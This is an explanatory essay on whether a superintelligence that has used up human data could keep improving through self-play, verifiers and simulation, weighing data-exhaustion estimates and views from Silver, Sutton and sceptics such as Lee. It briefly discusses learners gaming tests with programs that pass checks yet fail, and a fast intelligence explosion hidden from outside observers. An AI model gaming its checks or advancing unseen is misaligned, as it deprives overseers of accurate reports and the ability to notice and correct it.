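# Could a superintelligence that has used up human data keep improving through its own feedback loops and simulated evolution?

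## What it means to run out of human data and go on learning

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, get most of their abilities from training on human data, meaning the text, images, demonstrations and ratings that people produce. The supply of this data is finite and has grown much more slowly than developers' demand for it. One proposal is that a capable enough system could do without new human data by setting its own problems, checking its own answers, and using computer searches to find better programs and designs. Some researchers think this could take AI far beyond what people know. Others think it would stall, because new knowledge has to come from observing the world, which takes time.

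A superintelligence is an AI system that far outperforms the best human experts at nearly every kind of intellectual work, from scientific research to running a company. A chess program that beats every grandmaster doesn't qualify, because it is superhuman only at chess. Superintelligence also exceeds general intelligence. *AI in 2030*, a forecast by Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI development, defines general intelligence as the ability to perform any cognitive task at the level of a skilled human.

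### Learning from people, then from checks

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, they run it over an enormous body of text cut into tokens. These are words or pieces of words, and each averages about 0.8 of an English word. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token the human author wrote a little more likely. Much of the text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains, regularly crawls and archives billions of web pages. Typical training sets contain 200 billion to 20 trillion tokens, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026).

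Post-training refines the pretrained model. Developers train it on examples of good answers, then usually apply reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The model writes several attempts at a problem, each attempt receives a reward score, and training raises the probability of whatever the better attempts contained.

Both stages need a learning signal, which marks some of a learner's outputs as better than others so that the learner can change. In pre-training, the signal is the next word the author wrote. In reinforcement learning, it is a score, which can come from human raters or a verifier. A verifier checks an answer without relying on the learner's own assessment, for example by running a program against a set of tests or a formal proof through proof-checking software. A verifier that returns a graded score, such as how fast a program runs, is an evaluator, and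 it can rank candidates as well as pass or fail them.

Verifiers, which check a model's answers automatically, let a small amount of human data yield far more training material. Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, generated trillions of tokens of attempts from tens of millions of tokens of human-made material with checkable answers. That is on the order of a hundred thousand machine-written tokens for every human one. People still supplied the problems, but nobody had to mark the attempts. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised in heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, found that improvements increasingly come from post-training, the stage that includes this kind of training.

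### How much text there is

Epoch AI researchers Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) also estimated, in *Will we run out of data?*, that the usable stock of public human text is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If trends continued, they expected a single training run to use all of it between 2026 and 2032 (an 80% interval), with a median of 2028.

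Villalobos and colleagues estimated the size of the web at about 250 billion pages, using Google's index as a stand-in for everything search engines can reach. An average page holds some 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes, which gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. A simulation over the plausible range of each factor gives a median of 510 trillion, with a spread from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Much of this text is worthless for training, and filtering experiments suggested that, after removing duplicates, developers can use between 10% and 40% of it without hurting performance much. But a model can train on the same text more than once, which they treat as worth at most a fivefold increase. Counting a fifth of the 510 trillion tokens three times gives about 300 trillion.

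The date also depends on demand. Training sets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year, and the largest stood at around 10 trillion tokens. The forecast gives this trend equal weight with a second projection, from computing power. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and earlier research had found that a model makes the best use of a given amount of computation at about 20 tokens per parameter. With *C* FLOP to spend, the best dataset size is therefore

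D = √(20*C*/6).

A run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need about 400 trillion tokens, roughly the projected stock in 2028. Many developers train a smaller model on more text than the rule calls for, because small models are cheaper to run. Fivefold "overtraining" of this kind brings the date when the stock runs out forward to 2027, and hundredfold overtraining brings it forward to 2025.

The estimated stock of text is uncertain by a factor of about three in each direction, but this has a limited effect on the date it runs out. At 2.4-fold growth a year, even a tenfold error in the stock moves that date by less than three years. A change in the growth trend or in what counts as usable text could move it much further, and what counts as usable has already changed. In the 2022 version of the analysis, Epoch projected that high-quality text would run out by 2024. Villalobos and colleagues pushed the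 date back after other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages can outperform curated collections of books and papers, and that training on the same data a few times does little harm.

Epoch AI's later forecast, which Google DeepMind commissioned, keeps the earlier range for the stock of human text and raises the estimated growth rate of datasets to 2.7-fold a year. It concludes that human text might run out before 2030 but that data in general will not. It is hard to tell from outside whether any company has already run out of human text. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of the training sets behind several of their largest models. Elon Musk has claimed that "all human data for AI training has been exhausted", and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has claimed that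 the world has reached "peak data". OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* quotes both and rejects the framing.

### Why "exhausted" is relative

A model that has seen all the available text can still improve by training on it again. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained small models on the same text for up to sixteen passes and measured how much fresh text would have brought the same improvement. A token on its second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of the repeats fell to half after about 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 passes, where D is the number of training tokens, including repeats, and N is the number of parameters. This is around five passes at 20 tokens per parameter and about ten at 300.

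But repeating a fixed pool of text stopped improving the predicted results near the half-value point, and more computation beyond that made them worse. The cause is overfitting, in which the model fits its training text so closely that it gets worse at text it has not seen. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) found that strong weight decay, a standard remedy that penalises large parameter values, reduced overfitting by about 70%. All of these experiments used models much smaller than commercial ones, so the exact pass counts may not carry over.

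Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social platforms and messaging apps each hold roughly a quadrillion tokens of private text, far more than the searchable web. Using all of it would delay the date when human text runs out by only about a year and a half, because demand more than doubles every year. It would also be hard to use, because people wrote those messages without expecting anyone to train on them, the average quality is probably low, and the text is split among rival companies. Some owners do license their content; Stanford HAI reports that the *New York Times* agreed to do so with Amazon in May 2025.

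Epoch's estimates for other media have changed. In the 2024 paper, Epoch estimated that the web's images and video amounted to about 1,650 trillion token-equivalents, roughly three times the raw text, and concluded that this was too little to prevent a bottleneck. In *AI in 2030*, it says such data might enlarge the stock tenfold or more, but acknowledges that it is unclear how to convert pictures into tokens. Nobody yet knows how much a model learns about, say, chemistry from a second of video, so the larger figure is not yet very useful.

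New writing adds to the supply of human data only slowly. Common Crawl holds over 300 billion pages and adds three to five billion a month, so it grows by 12% to 20% a year, while training datasets more than double. AI systems have also generated over half of newly published online content since January 2025, according to a Graphite analysis cited by Stanford HAI. Paying people to write more is not a practical solution. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

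That leaves synthetic data, which is training data made by an AI system. Careless use can lead to model collapse, in which models lose quality and variety as they train repeatedly on their own output. Stanford HAI's survey still finds no definitive evidence that synthetic data can fully make up for missing human data in pre-training. Mixing synthetic and real data sometimes makes training five or ten times faster, but the finished model is no better than one trained on real data alone. The survey does find synthetic data effective in post-training. Verifiers probably contribute to this by letting developers discard bad output.

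### Quantity, quality and coverage

*Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, divides the ways of running out of data into shortages of quantity, quality and coverage. A developer is short of quantity when it needs more of what it already has, such as more encyclopedia articles or more coding exercises of the same difficulty. It is short of quality when the data shows the right skill at too low a level. For example, student answers to hard mathematics problems are plentiful, but step-by-step solutions by experts are scarce. It is short of coverage when the data leaves out a skill altogether. The web contains many finished financial models in Excel but very few records of an analyst building one, and little about how to operate the machines in a particular factory.

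Epoch's estimate of 300 trillion tokens measures the quantity of text, with a rough adjustment for quality, but not its coverage. A self-teaching system could easily add quantity by generating more exercises. Producing work better than any in the training set is harder, though possible where there is a way to tell better from worse. Gaps in coverage are the hardest to fill when the missing facts are about the world, because no amount of computation on existing text will reveal how a machine behaves if that text neither states nor implies it.

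### The argument, premise by premise

The case for learning without end from one's own efforts is a bootstrapping argument, and it runs as follows.

1. Human data stops teaching: the system has learned what it can from people's text, demonstrations and ratings.
2. The system can pose new problems that no person has set.
3. Something independent of the system can check its answers.
4. Computation makes trying and checking cheap, so the system can do both on a scale that people cannot match.
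5. What it learns in this way carries over to the real world.

If all five hold, the system can go on improving past human knowledge.

Premise 1 need not be literally true, and given the leftovers described above, it probably never will be. The argument requires only that a learner improve more from another hour of computation on problems it makes itself than from another hour on human data it has already seen. When that point arrives depends on sample efficiency, which is how much a learner gains from a given amount of data.

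Premises 2 to 4 describe a closed loop, a system that makes its own problems, answers and training data and takes in no new observations of the world. One form is self-play, in which the system learns by supplying both sides of a contest or exercise, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did. Another is simulated evolution, in which a computer repeatedly varies candidate programs, designs or agents and an evaluator selects which survive.

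Within the loop, premise 3 matters most. Epoch AI points out that in many fields a solution is easy to check even when it is hard to find, and software with a good set of tests is the standard example. Where no such test exists, developers can use another language model as the judge. That may work well enough in practice, but it weakens the independence that premise 3 requires, because two models trained on the same text are likely to make the same mistakes. Premise 4 depends on cost. OpenAI was already generating around 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024, or tens of trillions a year, but each useful attempt may also need a simulated environment to run in and a judge to score it.

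Premise 5 extends the argument to the physical world. A proof that is valid in a proof checker is valid everywhere, but a robot that walks in a simulator may fall over on gravel. Engineers call this loss of performance the sim-to-real gap.

How much the argument relies on premise 5 depends on which of two conclusions it is meant to support. The weaker is that a closed loop can make a system superhuman in domains with exact rules, such as board games, formal mathematics and much of programming. The rules cover everything relevant in those domains, and the computer already contains them, so premises 3 and 5 are almost automatically satisfied. Superintelligence requires the stronger conclusion, that a closed loop can make a system superhuman in all of science and practical life, including medicine, engineering and politics. The loop would then need trustworthy checks in fields that have no exact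 ones, and its results would have to hold up with real patients, materials and voters.

Success on the weak claim is poor evidence for the strong one unless the skill transfers. Villalobos and colleagues consider synthetic data one of the most promising ways around the data shortage because of results in mathematics, programming and games, but they are less sure that it helps in areas where checking is harder. They also expect that learning from interaction with the real world "will probably become necessary at some point" for AI to surpass human knowledge of that world. Forethought's essay describes an intermediate possibility, in which the loop discovers a better way of learning and the system then needs only modest amounts of real data.

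The answer matters to people who study catastrophic risks from AI because it affects how fast, and how visibly, a system could pass human ability. Their fast scenario is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software, the improved systems do so faster, and progress accelerates with little growth in hardware. If the strong claim is true, this process could continue to superintelligence inside a data centre, at a pace set by chips and electricity, and outsiders might notice little besides the electricity use. If the claim is false, the system must at some point run experiments, fit sensors or watch people work, which takes months or years and involves suppliers, laboratories and regulators who can see that something is happening.

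## The case that a system could generate its own learning signal

A system trained to reproduce what people write gets better at writing what a person might have written, so researchers who expect AI to go well past human knowledge want it to learn from the results of its own actions instead. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by David Silver and Richard Sutton, is the best-known statement of this view. Silver led the development of AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. They predict that a new generation of agents, AI systems that take actions as well as answer questions, will become superhuman "by learning predominantly from experience", meaning from data that an agent generates by interacting with its environment.

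In an interview for WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path* (2026), Silver compared human data to a fossil fuel that "has provided an amazing shortcut". Systems that learn for themselves would be like a renewable fuel, he said, because they could keep learning "forever, without limit".

### Why human data sets a ceiling

Part of Silver and Sutton's case is that developers have already used, or soon will use, most of the human data that could still improve a strong agent in mathematics, coding and science. This is a shortage of quality more than of quantity. The rest of their case concerns what human data contains, so it would still apply even if people wrote much more.

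The training set does not include theorems that nobody has proved or technologies that nobody has invented. Human ratings are a further limit, because when an expert scores an agent's proposal before anyone has tried it, the score reflects the expert's expectations. If an unusual treatment plan would work but the rater thinks it foolish, training makes the agent less likely to suggest it again. Silver and Sutton call the result an "impenetrable ceiling" on the agent's performance.

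Human data also passes on human mistakes. In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton suggest that an agent trained on expert answers from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by running experiments and revising their principles. Silver described a similar thought experiment to WIRED, in which a language model released into a society that believed the world was flat would go on believing it, even if the model kept improving its own code.

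Human ratings probably limit an agent less than this argument suggests. A rater can often recognise work that she could not have produced, so an agent trained on ratings may exceed its raters by some margin. A model trained on the work of thousands of specialists can also combine knowledge that no single person has. The objection to ratings does not apply where a verifier has replaced the human rater, as in much of mathematics and programming. In fields where people still rate the work, it is reasonable to claim that an agent has no way to learn that all its raters are wrong.

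### What learning from experience would involve

Silver and Sutton describe four ways in which agents of this kind would differ from a chatbot. First, each agent would have a long, continuing stream of experience, while a chatbot typically handles one short exchange and carries little over to the next. Such an agent could follow a person's sleep, diet and exercise for months, learn which advice had helped, and accept worse results in the short term for better results over the year.

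The agents would also act and observe beyond conversation. Agents already run code and operate computers through the same interfaces that people use. Silver and Sutton imagine them reading environmental sensors, pointing telescopes and controlling robotic arms in laboratories.

Silver and Sutton's proposal about rewards matters most here because it replaces the source of the learning signal. They want grounded rewards, which measure an action's effects. A language tutor could earn reward from its student's exam results, and an agent designing materials from their measured strength. People can still supply the measurement. Someone who eats a cake and says it was good gives a grounded reward, whereas an expert who only reads the recipe gives a prejudgement.

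A single measurement makes a poor goal for a general assistant, so "Welcome to the Era of Experience" sketches a system with two levels. A neural network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs a single number, the reward. If the user wants to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps walked. The agent learns by trial and error to raise the reward, while the user's occasional reports of satisfaction adjust how the network calculates it. A small amount of human data could then guide a large amount of learning. The system would generate its own attempts, but its learning signal would still depend on results from the environment and on people's feedback about which results count.

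The last feature Silver and Sutton describe is reasoning that need not follow human patterns. Today's models mostly reason in written language, and Silver and Sutton doubt that human language is the most efficient medium for thought. An agent might discover a better one by keeping whatever ways of reasoning lead to success. It could also learn a world model, which predicts the result of each possible action, and use it to plan.

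Silver and Sutton's main evidence is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes proofs in a formal language which software can check line by line. AlphaProof started from about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by working with the proof checker. It later reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is good evidence that a system can generate a thousand times as much data as humans gave it and improve by learning from it. But the proof checker gave instant and exact feedback, which no health adviser or climate scientist gets. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning systems succeeded at board games and video games but never moved from simulations with precise rewards to open-ended problems in the real world.

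Four further arguments each support a different part of the bootstrapping argument, which holds that a system could get beyond human knowledge largely on its own.

### Patterns that nobody has found

A system that has run out of new text can still learn more from the old text. Each specialist has read only a tiny part of the scientific literature, so it may imply a great deal that no one has put together. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some papers described how fish oil makes blood less viscous, while others described unusually viscous blood in patients with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulatory disorder of the fingers and toes. Hardly anyone had connected the two. Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment without doing any experiments.

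Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, took this idea much further in his 2008 story *That Alien Message*. In it, a humanity far more intelligent than ours sees the stars flicker in a coded pattern. Its scientists work out that they are slowly receiving pictures from another universe, frame by frame, and infer that universe's physics from very few of them. They eventually learn that they live in a simulation run by beings who think much more slowly than they do and don't realize how much they have revealed. Yudkowsky's point is that people who built a superintelligence would be in the position of those slow beings. He claims that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

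If he is right, premise 1 of the bootstrapping argument (that a system stops learning from human data) matters much less, because a better learner could learn more from the same data. His argument also supports premise 5, that the results carry over to the real world. Much human data records real observations, so a pattern found in it may well be a fact about the world.

The webcam example shows a limit of reasoning from existing data. For an apple falling near the ground, the predictions of Newton's theory and general relativity differ by something like one part in a billion, while a webcam might locate the apple to one part in a thousand. The reasoner could think of general relativity, which is all Yudkowsky claims, but it could not use the video to determine which theory was right. A more intelligent reasoner comes up with more hypotheses that fit the data, but choosing among them may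 require a measurement that nobody has made. Doctors likewise had to test Swanson's proposal by giving fish oil to patients in a controlled trial.

The argument also seems to conflict with Silver's flat-earth example. A society of flat-earthers might still have written down that ships disappear hull first, that the Earth casts a round shadow on the Moon, and that travellers see different stars in the south. A sufficiently good reader could work out the shape of the Earth from those reports, but not if the society had written down only its opinions. So how far a system can get on old data depends on how many raw observations the data contains, which surely differs between fields. Astronomers publish enormous archives of measurements, for example, while much of what a factory technician knows has never been recorded.

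### Checking is easier than solving, and computers can try many times

Premise 3, the independent check, is easiest to meet where a solution is much harder to find than to check. Factoring large numbers is an extreme case. A computer can multiply two 300-digit prime numbers in a tiny fraction of a second, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer recover them from their product alone in a reasonable time.

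Where such a gap exists, a learner can improve without a teacher who knows the answers. Cheap computation (premise 4) makes this possible on a large scale, because a company can run many copies of a model at once, each working faster than a person and without rest.

A little arithmetic shows both the strength of this and its weakness. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is

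1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*,

so the learner needs roughly 1/*p* attempts. Suppose that each attempt and its check take a thousandth of a second. A problem with a one-in-a-million chance of success takes about 17 minutes. At one chance in 10¹⁵, a single machine would need some 32,000 years, while a million machines would need under twelve days. That is an enormous advantage over any human team. But difficulty can grow faster than any stock of machines: at one chance in 10³⁰, the same million machines would need far longer than the age of the universe. Brute repetition is therefore never enough. The learner has to raise *p* by carrying over what it learned from easier problems, and whether it can is a question about learning, which no quantity of hardware answers.

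It is also generous to assume that the attempts are independent. A million copies of one model have the same training and tend to produce the same ideas, so the millionth attempt may add little to the first thousand. Developers can add randomness, but that won't necessarily produce a different approach to the problem.

Thinking faster helps less when ideas have to be checked in the physical world. If waiting for experiments takes up a quarter of a research project, then making all the thinking instantaneous speeds up the project at most fourfold. If waiting takes up nine-tenths, the project speeds up by only about 11%. Running more copies of the system helps only if the experiments can run side by side, which requires paying for the laboratories.

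Checks can also be wrong. A proof checker leaves almost no room for error once someone has stated the theorem correctly, but a set of software tests covers only the cases its author thought of. A learner making millions of attempts will eventually find a program that passes every test and doesn't work. Silver and Sutton recognise this danger in rewards generally. They compare it to people gaming a target, and propose changing the reward when people show concern. That is sensible as long as people can see the problem, but it brings back the human rater just when the agent has become hard to judge, which weakens the claim that grounded rewards remove the ceiling.

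### Systems that invent their own curriculum

A learner gains nothing from practising problems it has already mastered, and it gets no successes to learn from if the problems are impossible. Premise 2 therefore requires an endless supply of new problems that get harder at about the rate the learner improves. Silver and Sutton likewise argue that as an agent gets stronger, it will outstrip any fixed procedure for generating its training data.

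Jeff Clune, a computer scientist, proposed a way to meet this demand in a 2019 paper on what he called AI-generating algorithms. Most researchers build AI by hand, inventing one component after another in the hope of fitting them together. Clune suggested automating the design of the network, the design of the learning algorithm, and the creation of environments to learn in. He thinks this is possible mainly because evolution, a simple process with no designer, produced human intelligence.

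POET, a program Clune developed with colleagues, shows the third part on a small scale. It creates obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers by making small changes to existing courses, and keeps only those that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. It also moves walkers between courses, because a gait learned on one is sometimes the best starting point for another. POET's walkers learned to cross some courses that walkers trained directly on those courses could not, because they had learned something on the intermediate courses that direct training did not provide.

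EQT Ventures, an investor in Silver's new company, makes the same argument from evolution. It argues that life had no earlier intelligence to imitate, only survival as feedback, yet evolution still produced minds that can do mathematics. This shows that intelligence can arise without imitation. It is much weaker evidence that it can arise in simulation, because evolution tested every organism against the real world, across a whole planet and over billions of years.

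Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind formally defined the idea in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024). They consider a system that produces a sequence of artifacts, such as game strategies, proofs or designs, and an observer who tries to predict later artifacts from earlier ones. *L*(*t*, *T*) is the observer's expected error in predicting artifact *T* after seeing the first *t*. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions.

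- Novelty: for an observer who stops watching at *t*, the artifacts become harder to predict. However large *T* is, some later *T*′ has *L*(*t*, *T*′) > *L*(*t*, *T*).
- Learnability: an observer who watches for longer predicts better. If *t*′ is later than *t*, and both come before *T*, then *L*(*t*′, *T*) < *L*(*t*, *T*).

Together the conditions exclude some things that seem creative. A television showing static never repeats itself, but watching it longer doesn't help anyone predict the next frame, so it fails the learnability condition. A model trained once on a fixed collection of text fails the novelty condition, because an observer could eventually learn everything it is likely to produce. AlphaGo's play kept surprising experts, who could still study its games and learn from them, so it meets both conditions, but only within Go.

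Hughes and colleagues argue that a superhuman system must be open-ended, and it is hard to see how one could keep making discoveries without meeting both conditions of the definition. But an open-ended system isn't necessarily superhuman. A program that invented increasingly intricate board games could satisfy the definition for as long as it ran without ever learning anything about proteins. Something has to direct the system towards novelty that is valuable. Hughes and colleagues propose using large models trained on human data, which have absorbed a rough sense of what people find interesting. This is practical, but human data would still shape which problems the system poses long after it had stopped supplying the solutions.

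### Whether the experience is simulated or real

Silver left Google DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence, a London company, to put the idea into practice. The company raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion, according to WIRED. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026) calls this the largest seed investment ever made in Europe. Four of the six new cofounders worked with Silver at DeepMind, and three of those four helped build AlphaStar, which beat top human players at the video game StarCraft II. In June 2026 the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026).

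Ineffable intends to use no human data, whereas Silver and Sutton's essay allowed for agents that begin with it, as AlphaProof did. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin describe a "superlearner" that starts without pre-training and learns only from the consequences of its actions "in a world built to teach it". They are partners at Sequoia Capital, which co-led the investment in Ineffable, so their enthusiasm is not independent evidence. Silver's precedent is AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess and Go without studying human games.

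The company has advertised for engineers to build "Simulated Universes", as a listing on Fast AI Jobs shows. FutureSearch's *In which domain will Ineffable Intelligence's first headline public result be* (2026) gives a secondhand account of simulated worlds called "crucibles", on the scale of a large online game, in which millions of agents interact under the rules of a physics engine. The designers would set simple objectives and hope that trade, communication and tool use emerge. The company would wait to work in the physical world until the simulations had produced enough evidence of capability and safety. FutureSearch found no paper, benchmark result or public demonstration from the company, so for now the case for the plan depends on Silver's record with games. He has reportedly promised "extremely strong evidence" by about October 2027.

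A simulated world is a very different source of experience from the one described in much of Silver and Sutton's 2025 essay. They wrote that an agent without grounding in real-world data "will become an echo chamber of existing human knowledge". A simulator is built from existing human knowledge, because its programmers write in the physics they know. Huang and Lin imagine a machine that "derives the laws of physics from first principles", but an agent experimenting inside a physics engine would discover the engine's rules, including any that are wrong about the real world.

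Whether an agent learns from simulated or real experience determines which premises of the bootstrapping argument hold. In a simulation, trials are cheap, fast and easy to run in parallel, so premise 4 is secure, but premise 5 is in doubt because the lessons may not carry over to the real world. With real experience, premise 5 is secure because the agent learns directly from real patients or materials, but premise 4 is in doubt because each trial takes as long as the body or the material takes to respond. Silver and Sutton accept this delay, noting that drug trials "cannot be completed overnight" and suggesting that it may act as "a natural brake" on AI self-improvement. An agent that learns this way no longer learns in a closed loop, and their essay does not imply that it could race to superintelligence inside a data centre.

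A more modest argument for simulation is that it could teach an agent how to learn. A child who plays with building blocks learns few facts that matter later, but does learn how to try things, notice failures and plan. An agent trained in many varied simulated worlds might likewise become generally better at investigating unfamiliar environments, and then need relatively little time in the real world. The simulators wouldn't need to be accurate, only varied enough that no single trick works in all of them. Sutton, who now runs a separate company, Oak Lab, is doubtful about relying on simulators. He argues in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that the world is vastly more complex than any of them. A fair test of Ineffable's approach would be to put one of its agents into an environment that its designers had not built, ideally a physical one, and measure how quickly it learned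 compared with a system trained on human data.

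## The case that new knowledge has to come from the world

Most people who doubt that a closed loop could reach superintelligence accept that machines can teach themselves some things, but they question where the learning signal would come from once a system knows everything people know. Turtel, who posts on the forum LessWrong as bturtel, argues that people can't teach a system what nobody knows, as Silver and Sutton also argue. Turtel concludes that a superintelligence needs exploration, which means trying strategies that human data doesn't contain. It also needs ground-truth feedback, which shows whether a strategy works even when no person could recognise it as right.

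Turtel's examples of success are AlphaGo, AlphaZero and AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that predicts a protein's shape. AlphaZero's feedback came from the rules of its games, which a computer can apply for as long as it runs, but AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had already worked out over several decades. The sceptical case depends on most of science being more like protein prediction, which needed those laboratory measurements, than like Go.

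A commenter on the post replied that one system could combine the abilities of the best human minds in every field and find unnoticed patterns in old data, as Swanson did with fish oil. The commenter also said that software built on known physics, chemistry and biology could answer many questions that scientists know how to investigate but have never asked. These are good reasons to expect a system to get past human knowledge without new observations. But the commenter claimed only that it would get "at least somewhat beyond" what people have concluded, and expected it to need new data after that.

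### Winning the real game

The journalist Timothy B. Lee develops the argument in *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, published in Understanding AI. The article probably dates from around the turn of 2024, before the reasoning models that learn mathematics and programming from verifiers. It answers readers of an essay Lee published in November, and the comments under that essay discuss DALL-E 3, an image generator that OpenAI released in autumn 2023.

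In the November essay, Lee argued that chess is a misleading guide to AI because a chess program can look many moves ahead, which is rarely possible in life. Readers pointed out that AlphaZero relies on self-play rather than brute search, and thought a system could learn practical skills the same way in a simulated world. Lee replied that a program that wins at chess has won a real game, even if the board exists only in a computer, whereas landing a simulated rocket is a different problem from landing a real one, and probably an easier one.

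This matters more for some tasks than for others. Lee accepts, with some caveats, that OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation well enough for it to solve a real Rubik's Cube. A street is harder to simulate because it has people in it, and predicting how a police officer will direct traffic would require modeling what the officer is thinking. Lee argues that Waymo's driving simulator is as good as it is because the company could check it against tens of millions of miles of real driving.

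Some problems have no such record. Lee imagines China's leader asking an AI for the best way to invade Taiwan. The answer depends on where Taiwan's troops are, what weapons its allies have kept secret, and how soldiers and voters would react. The AI can't work out these facts by reasoning from first principles, and China can't stage practice invasions to collect data.

Lee's rocket example is more persuasive because it contains no hidden opponents. Nobody can simulate a rocket atom by atom, so engineers have to decide what to leave out. They can leave out fuel sloshing in the tanks only if it doesn't matter, and they learn whether it does from rockets that have veered off course. An engineer who already understood every way a rocket could fail could avoid those failures in the first prototype. The simulator is least reliable about failures nobody has thought of, which are the ones engineers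 most need it to reveal. Lee concludes that real data is "an essential precondition for creating a realistic simulation", so simulation can't replace it.

A commenter on Understanding AI argued against this position by pointing to skyscrapers. Engineers design them by calculation rather than trial and error, and even a completely new design usually stands the first time. If better planning can reduce the number of tests from ten to one, the commenter asked, why not to zero? But structural engineers can rely on calculation because others have spent more than a century measuring steel, concrete, wind and soil, and investigating collapses. Skyscrapers show that old data can be enough for a new design when the design stays within the range of what people have already measured, and a new kind of rocket engine may fall outside that range.

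The same commenter made the stronger point that a superintelligence could still rely on tests and outpace people, if it needed few enough tests and ran them quickly enough in parallel. Lee's argument doesn't rule this out, because it shows that some real data is necessary but not how much.

### Physics as a larger rule book

Isaac King, one of the readers Lee was answering, rejects the contrast between games and life altogether. In a comment on Understanding AI, he argued that the real world also follows fairly simple rules, the laws of physics. A chess player has about 35 options at each move and the world offers vastly more, but King thinks they differ only in size. Looking ten moves ahead in chess, counting each side's moves separately, already means about 35¹⁰ sequences, or nearly 3 quadrillion. Chess programs succeeded by learning which ones to ignore. King also pointed to StarCraft,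 which AI learned to play well even though it couldn't see everything its opponent was doing.

King is right that a large number of possibilities doesn't by itself prevent learning. But a chess program has the exact position on the board as well as the rules, without having to measure anything. The laws of physics describe how a situation changes, but not what it is now. A single gram of water contains about 3 × 10²² molecules, and no instrument could record where they all are.

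Approximate knowledge of the starting position is enough for some predictions and nearly useless for others. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, a small error ε in the starting measurements grows roughly as ε*e*^(λ*t*), where *t* is time and λ is the rate of growth. The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size Δ, at

*t* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/ε).

Better reasoning can't recover what the measurements missed, and even much more accurate measurements extend a forecast only a little, because its range grows with the logarithm of their accuracy. If errors double every two days, measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately adds about 20 days.

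King's partial answer to this was to give the system far more measurements. He noted that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, produces over a petabyte of data a day, and suggested that an AI that learned to predict physics could also predict people, since people are physical systems. The second step is weak because collider data describes proton collisions, and a system could learn all of it without finding out how a cell works or what a voter wants. Another reader made much the same objection, pointing out that AI can predict how proteins fold but not how they interact to build even one cell.

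The two sides later moved closer together. A reply to Lee's article on Understanding AI, apparently by King judging by its wording, accepts that a superintelligence "will certainly still need external data". They still disagree about how much better a superintelligence's simulations would be than those people build, and how much power that would give it.

### The big world hypothesis

Khurram Javed, who founded the company Oak Lab with Richard Sutton, has a more general reason for thinking that a system can't finish learning in advance. The Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute's *AI Seminar Series 2023 Khurram Javed* (2023) gives his definition of the big world hypothesis, which is that for many problems, the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent. The agent therefore couldn't represent the best possible way of behaving "even in the limit of infinite data" and has to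 rely on approximations. An approximation that works well in one part of the world will work badly in another, so the agent has to keep adjusting as its surroundings change.

For example, a household robot doesn't have room in its memory for every kitchen on Earth, but it can learn the one it works in and update what it knows when the owner moves the plates. A training set prepared beforehand couldn't have included the plates' new location.

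*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) puts the idea into mathematical form. It treats the environment as one unbounded computation that can run any algorithm, and in which each small part changes according to the same local rule. One example is Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of black and white cells where each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. An agent is a finite patch of the environment that takes in information across its boundary, updates its internal state and affects the cells outside. However large the agent becomes, the environment is larger.

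Lewandowski and colleagues give such agents the goal of behaving in ways that become more complex while remaining predictable from past experience. In practice, they measure how much lower an agent's prediction error is than that of a copy that has stopped learning. They prove that an agent's size always limits how well it can do, and show that any agent that stops learning falls short of the best it could achieve. They found that deep nonlinear networks, the kind behind most modern AI, struggled to keep learning in this setting. Simpler linear networks did better, and improved as they got larger.

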